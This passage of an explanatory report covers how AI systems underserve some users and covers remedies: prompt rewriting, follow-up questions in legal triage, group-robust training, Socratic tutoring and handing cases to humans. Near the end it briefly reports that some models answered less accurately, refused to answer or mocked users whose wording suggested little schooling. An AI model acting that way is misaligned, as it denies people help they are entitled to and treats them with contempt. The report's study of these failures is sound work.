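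After rewriting, the gap between low-literacy wording and expert prompting fell from 1.0 point to 0.5 and was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't show that it closed. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of gaps that fit the data) ran from 0.1 to 1.9 points before rewriting. Afterwards it ran from 1.8 points against low-literacy wording to 0.8 points in its favour. That range includes zero, so the gap is no longer significant, but it also includes the original 1.0 and larger gaps, so the gap could have closed, stayed the same or grown. The researchers would need enough questions to rule out any gap large enough to matter before they could say it had closed, and a test of the change itself to say it had shrunk.

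Even the original gap may have little to do with literacy. Compared with the original questions, low-literacy wording lowered scores by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, while the reasoning instructions raised them by 0.8. The rewriting tool adds guidance on reasoning, which may be why every version improved, including the expert one. A developer could add that guidance to every request without rewriting anything. The study compared ten pairs of wordings, so one significant result isn't very surprising. It is probably most useful as evidence that a recent model performs nearly as well when the wording is plain, as long as all the facts are there.

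Rewriting can't supply a fact the user left out, such as the $600 the tenant's landlord kept, and a polished message may make the model less likely to detect that something is missing. Jin and colleagues warn that rewriting can drop clinical details or add unsupported interpretations. For example, it might present a rash the patient only suspects as definite.

Developers can train a model to handle different wordings of a question consistently. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, describes two ways of doing this. They nearly halved the variance in a model's results on the same question, with little loss of overall accuracy.

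### Asking for the missing facts

*On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) describes a woman who told a new lawyer that a voodoo doll was harming her. After asking enough questions, the lawyer learned that a housemate was threatening the woman with violence, and helped her get a restraining order.

Their paper tests whether software can ask useful questions too. The tool FETCH sorts people's descriptions of their problems into legal categories, so that the Oregon State Bar can refer each person to a suitable lawyer. Several language models suggest follow-up questions, and another merges the suggestions.

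The researchers created 200 cases in which one hidden fact changes the right category. In one, someone's knee injury sounds like a personal injury claim, but the hidden fact is that it happened while they were stocking shelves at work, so it belongs under workers' compensation. If FETCH asked a question that the hidden fact would answer, it received the fact and classified the case again.

FETCH asked such a question in 138 cases (69%). The new fact corrected 18 wrong classifications and made 4 correct ones wrong. The largest benefit came in another 72 cases, where the first classification fitted what the person had written and the new fact moved it to the category that fitted the whole story. But in 26 cases, the classification stayed the same when the fact should have changed it. In total, 90 of the 138 cases (65%) ended in the category the researchers expected.

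The results varied greatly with the type of problem. The table shows six of the ten types, with 20 cases each.

| What the hidden fact decided | FETCH asked about it (%) | Expected category after learning it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Child custody or child support | 85 | 100 |
| Tenant or landlord | 95 | 95 |
| Employee or employer | 90 | 61 |
| Injury at work or elsewhere | 95 | 26 |
| Employment dispute or agency hearing | 20 | 0 |
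| Ordinary separation or domestic violence | 10 | 100 |

With injuries, FETCH nearly always asked the right question but often failed to act on the answer. With domestic violence, it asked in only 2 of 20 cases, though it acted on the answer both times. People who have suffered abuse may not mention it unless asked, which is why experts recommend asking about it in every family-law case. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest giving FETCH a fixed set of questions for such cases, worded carefully to avoid causing distress. A short checklist may be safer here than letting a model choose the questions.

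Good questions also needed a better model. The researchers first tried giving cheap models more detailed instructions. An AI judge's approval rose from 83% to 90%, but a lawyer who compared two versions slightly preferred the one with fewer instructions and mostly liked neither. Staff at the Bar were happy only after the researchers added GPT-5, at an estimated extra cost of $300 a year.

The simulated applicants always gave the hidden fact when FETCH asked for it. A real applicant might misunderstand the question, be afraid to answer or give up, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller. An earlier tool, which screened tenants for legal aid in Missouri, also had trouble choosing useful questions. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) reports that a lawyer reviewed 11 test conversations and found that the tool had missed helpful questions in 63% of them.

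In medicine, the benefit of asking questions also depends on how the system chooses them. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that lists possible diagnoses and then asks questions that help tell them apart. Its accuracy improved by up to about 27 percentage points. On the older MediQ benchmark, simply telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses less accurate, according to *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026).

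### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training reduces the average loss, which can leave a small group badly served. Group-robust optimisation replaces the average with the loss of whichever group the model serves worst:

**group-robust training: minimise the highest average loss of any group**

The training program gives each group a weight and repeats two steps. It raises the weights of the groups with the highest losses, then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

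In the earlier example, a voice assistant needed to wait 1 second for most speakers and 3 seconds for people who stutter, who supplied 2% of the recordings. Ordinary training set the wait at 1.04 seconds. Group-robust training would set it at 2 seconds, where both groups have the same loss (the squared difference between the actual wait and the wait they need). It would choose that setting however few recordings came from people who stutter. Their loss would fall from 3.84 to 1, while everyone else's would rise from almost nothing to 1. The average loss would rise from 0.08 to 1. A model that could learn a separate setting for each group wouldn't face this trade-off.

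Group-robust training also assumes that a high loss means poor service. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption can fail in speech recognition. They trained systems on several languages at once and treated each language as a group. With the type of loss they used, a long recording can have a higher loss than a short one even if its transcript has fewer errors. Spanish had many long recordings, so it got a large weight even though the systems already transcribed it well. Compared with ordinary training, group-robust training raised the average error rate in all 14 tests and worsened the result for the worst-served language in seven.

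Bartelds and colleagues then corrected the method by comparing equal amounts of audio and slowing the growth of weights that were already large. The corrected version improved the result for the worst-served language in all 14 tests and the average result in 13. The largest improvement was for a system whose worst language was Cantonese. Its character error rate, which is like the word error rate but counts characters, fell by 47.1%, from 97.2% to 51.4%, which is still too high for the transcript to be of much use.

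Recent work applies the idea to language models, though not always to groups of users. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) grouped maths problems by how often a model solved them and gave harder groups more weight in training. The share of problems that small Qwen models solved at least once in eight attempts rose by about 10% in relative terms. This approach needs no information about users, so it could in principle give more weight to any message a model handles badly. But a question that lacks a crucial fact would stay in the hardest group however long training continued, and training on it might only teach the model to guess.

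Giving a group extra weight in training also can't replace data from that group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines an existing method that learns what each group prefers from its ratings, then trains the model to please the least satisfied group. As the minority's share of the ratings shrank, the model's responses for that group got worse. Collecting more examples, as the Speech Accessibility Project did with recordings, addresses this more directly.

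Developers can also apply the principle without retraining a model. In *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 55 system prompts, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation, with five recent models. They used questions about health and personal finance, worded in 24 ways. The same questions got less complete answers when the wording suggested low literacy, though the difference was only about 0.1 points on a scale where most scores fell between 1 and 3.

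Xu and colleagues then looked for the mix of prompts that gave the best answers for the worst-served wording, while keeping the average almost as good as that of the best single prompt. A system using this mix would draw one prompt from it at random for each request. The worst score improved by 13.7% compared with using none of the prompts. But by their published figures, choosing the single prompt with the best average would have improved it by about 12%, so most of the benefit came from better instructions for everyone.

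Some methods are designed to make results equal across groups rather than to improve the worst results. They can do this by making the better-served group worse off, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls levelling down. In *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues simulated a related problem in reweighting, a common technique for models that predict events such as illness. Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, so that illness appears equally common in every group.

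In one simulation, reweighting made a small group's miss rate (the share of ill people the models missed) more like everyone else's, but about three-quarters of the change came from worse results for the small group. In that group, 13.5% of people were ill, compared with 10% of everyone else and 10.7% overall, so reweighting counted each ill member as only about 0.79 of a person (10.7 ÷ 13.5). The group's miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The simulated records were accurate, but if real records undercount a group's illnesses because its members can't get care, reweighting may partly correct the bias.

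### Stepping in without being asked

Khanmigo mostly waited for students to ask for help, and they seldom did. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) tested a tutor that offers help without being asked. They recruited 400 US adults who had failed to write an equation for a fence with one side missing. Each participant practised on three other fence problems and got one of four kinds of feedback.

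One group saw only the correct equation, and another also read a general explanation. A third group got the general explanation plus a language model's description of their own mistake. The fourth group talked with a Socratic tutor, which asks questions to lead the learner to the answer. When one participant left out a whole side of a yard because it had a gate, the tutor asked how much fencing the yard would need without the gate, then whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant got the equation right on the next attempt. If a learner still hadn't found the answer after six replies, the tutor gave it.

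The table shows average scores on a test immediately afterwards.

| Feedback | Harder versions of the practised problems (%) | Fence with a missing side (%) | Problem combining several skills (%) | Practice time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41 | 66 | 46 | 6.8 |
| General explanation | 48 | 64 | 41 | 6.8 |
| Explanation of own mistake | 42 | 60 | 36 | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutor | 54 | 66 | 42 | 13.3 |

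The tutor led people to the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). On the practised skills, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who read explanations. The researchers had predicted no benefit, and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The tutor made no detectable difference on the other two kinds of question, but people who used it found the session less frustrating. Explaining a person's own mistake was no better than a general explanation.

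The main drawback is that the tutored group spent nearly twice as long practising, and the others might have caught up if they had spent the same time on more problems. The participants were also adults paid to finish, whereas a tired teenager can quit. Those with the lowest starting scores found the tutor's questions especially undemanding compared with reading explanations, but there was no evidence that they learned more from the tutor than others did. Asher and colleagues expect little benefit for learners who are so far behind that even the smaller questions overwhelm them.

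A tutor can step in only when it detects a mistake. Participants typed their equations, and a program checked them against the correct answer. But a tutor that misreads 12 squares in a photograph as 9 would tell the student that a wrong answer was right.

### Passing the case to a person

When a system has low confidence in its answer, it can pass the case to someone who knows more. This can work very well if the system's errors tend to be among its low-confidence answers. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a medical system that estimates whether it has enough evidence for its diagnosis. When it sent the less certain half of its test cases to clinicians, that half included 96.6% of its misdiagnoses. Of the diagnoses it accepted without review, 98.9% were right. These figures imply that about 69% of its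 diagnoses in the cases it passed on were right, so clinicians would mostly be confirming correct answers.

An average like this may hide a difference between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can widen the accuracy gap on the cases it still decides. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases for group A and 75 of 100 for group B. Its confidence is low in 20 of group A's cases, which include 8 of the 10 errors, and in 30 of group B's, which include only 10 of the 25 errors. If it abstains on those cases, its accuracy on the rest rises to 97.5% for group A (78 of 80) but only to 78.6% for group B (55 of 70). The gap grows from 15 points to about 19 because the model makes more high-confidence errors on group B.

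The people who receive the cases can also misinterpret the handover. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians missed more diagnoses when an AI withheld some of its predictions. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, although the researchers had told them it indicated nothing either way. Only clinicians new to AI did worse.

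Models also tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that handing uncertain cases to humans therefore gives some people AI-assisted decisions and others unaided human decisions. The unaided decision may be better if a doctor is available. But if it means a long wait, the users with the fewest alternatives may wait most often, while people with more typical questions get an answer immediately.

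*READY or Not* (2026) makes the related point that the share of cases a system passes on does not measure what happens to them. Some health services do provide staff to receive them. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), doctors must rate every reply from Alan Health's chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. This kind of staffing takes a lot of time. For example, if a service has 1,000 conversations a day and passes half of them to professionals who spend ten minutes on each, it needs about 83 hours of professional time every day.

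Free legal services rarely have that capacity. In the US, people calling a legal aid programme may wait on hold for several hours, according to Steenhuis and Westermann. Their Missouri tool tells tenants whether they probably qualify before they wait, and its instructions emphasise above all not turning away anyone who qualifies. In tests of eight models from 2024, only 3 of 384 decisions were wrong rejections, while 49 were wrong acceptances and 83 were unnecessary questions. The tool also gives everyone the programme's phone number, as FETCH does on every screen. People who get a wrong answer can therefore still call, but they have to wait in the same queue.

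The right threshold for a handover therefore depends on the wait as well as on the system's accuracy:

**hand over if: expected harm from the system's answer > expected harm from the person's answer + harm from waiting**

An AI system at a clinic can refer every doubtful case to a doctor if one replies within 15 minutes. But for a tenant with a hearing on Thursday, a referral to a lawyer who is free in three weeks is little better than a refusal. The system could still tell her how to ask the court for more time, which papers to bring, and which part of her question it can't answer reliably.

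### Adapting to people without treating them worse

Many of these remedies would work better if the system knew something about the user. It could use simpler words for someone who reads with difficulty, ask more questions of someone who tends to leave things out, and refer someone with nobody else to ask to a human sooner. But the system would have to infer these traits from the user's wording, voice or earlier conversations, and the same cues led some models to answer less accurately, refuse to answer or mock the user. The system could also infer the wrong traits, for example by mistaking a doctor typing on a phone between patients for someone with little schooling.

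Developers can avoid some of this by having systems respond to what a user writes instead of who the user is. The Socratic tutor steps in after a wrong equation, whoever wrote it, and FETCH could ask everyone with a family-law problem about abuse. Xu and colleagues grouped questions by their wording, without asking a model to guess anyone's education. However, people who don't need the extra questions still have to answer them.

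Rewriting a user's message before the model answers it can remove some identity cues, but it may also remove information the model needs to pitch its reply at the right level. Someone who wrote "3 HIV medicines" could get back a paragraph about antiretroviral regimens.

Jin and colleagues suggest adapting to needs that users express while avoiding unreliable guesses about them. This respects people's choices, but a request for a simpler answer can still include the kind of cue that made Claude 3 Opus less accurate, as in "please use short words, I left school at twelve." Before offering simpler answers, a developer should test the model on the same questions with and without such a request, and check that the simpler answers are right just as often and leave out nothing the person needs.
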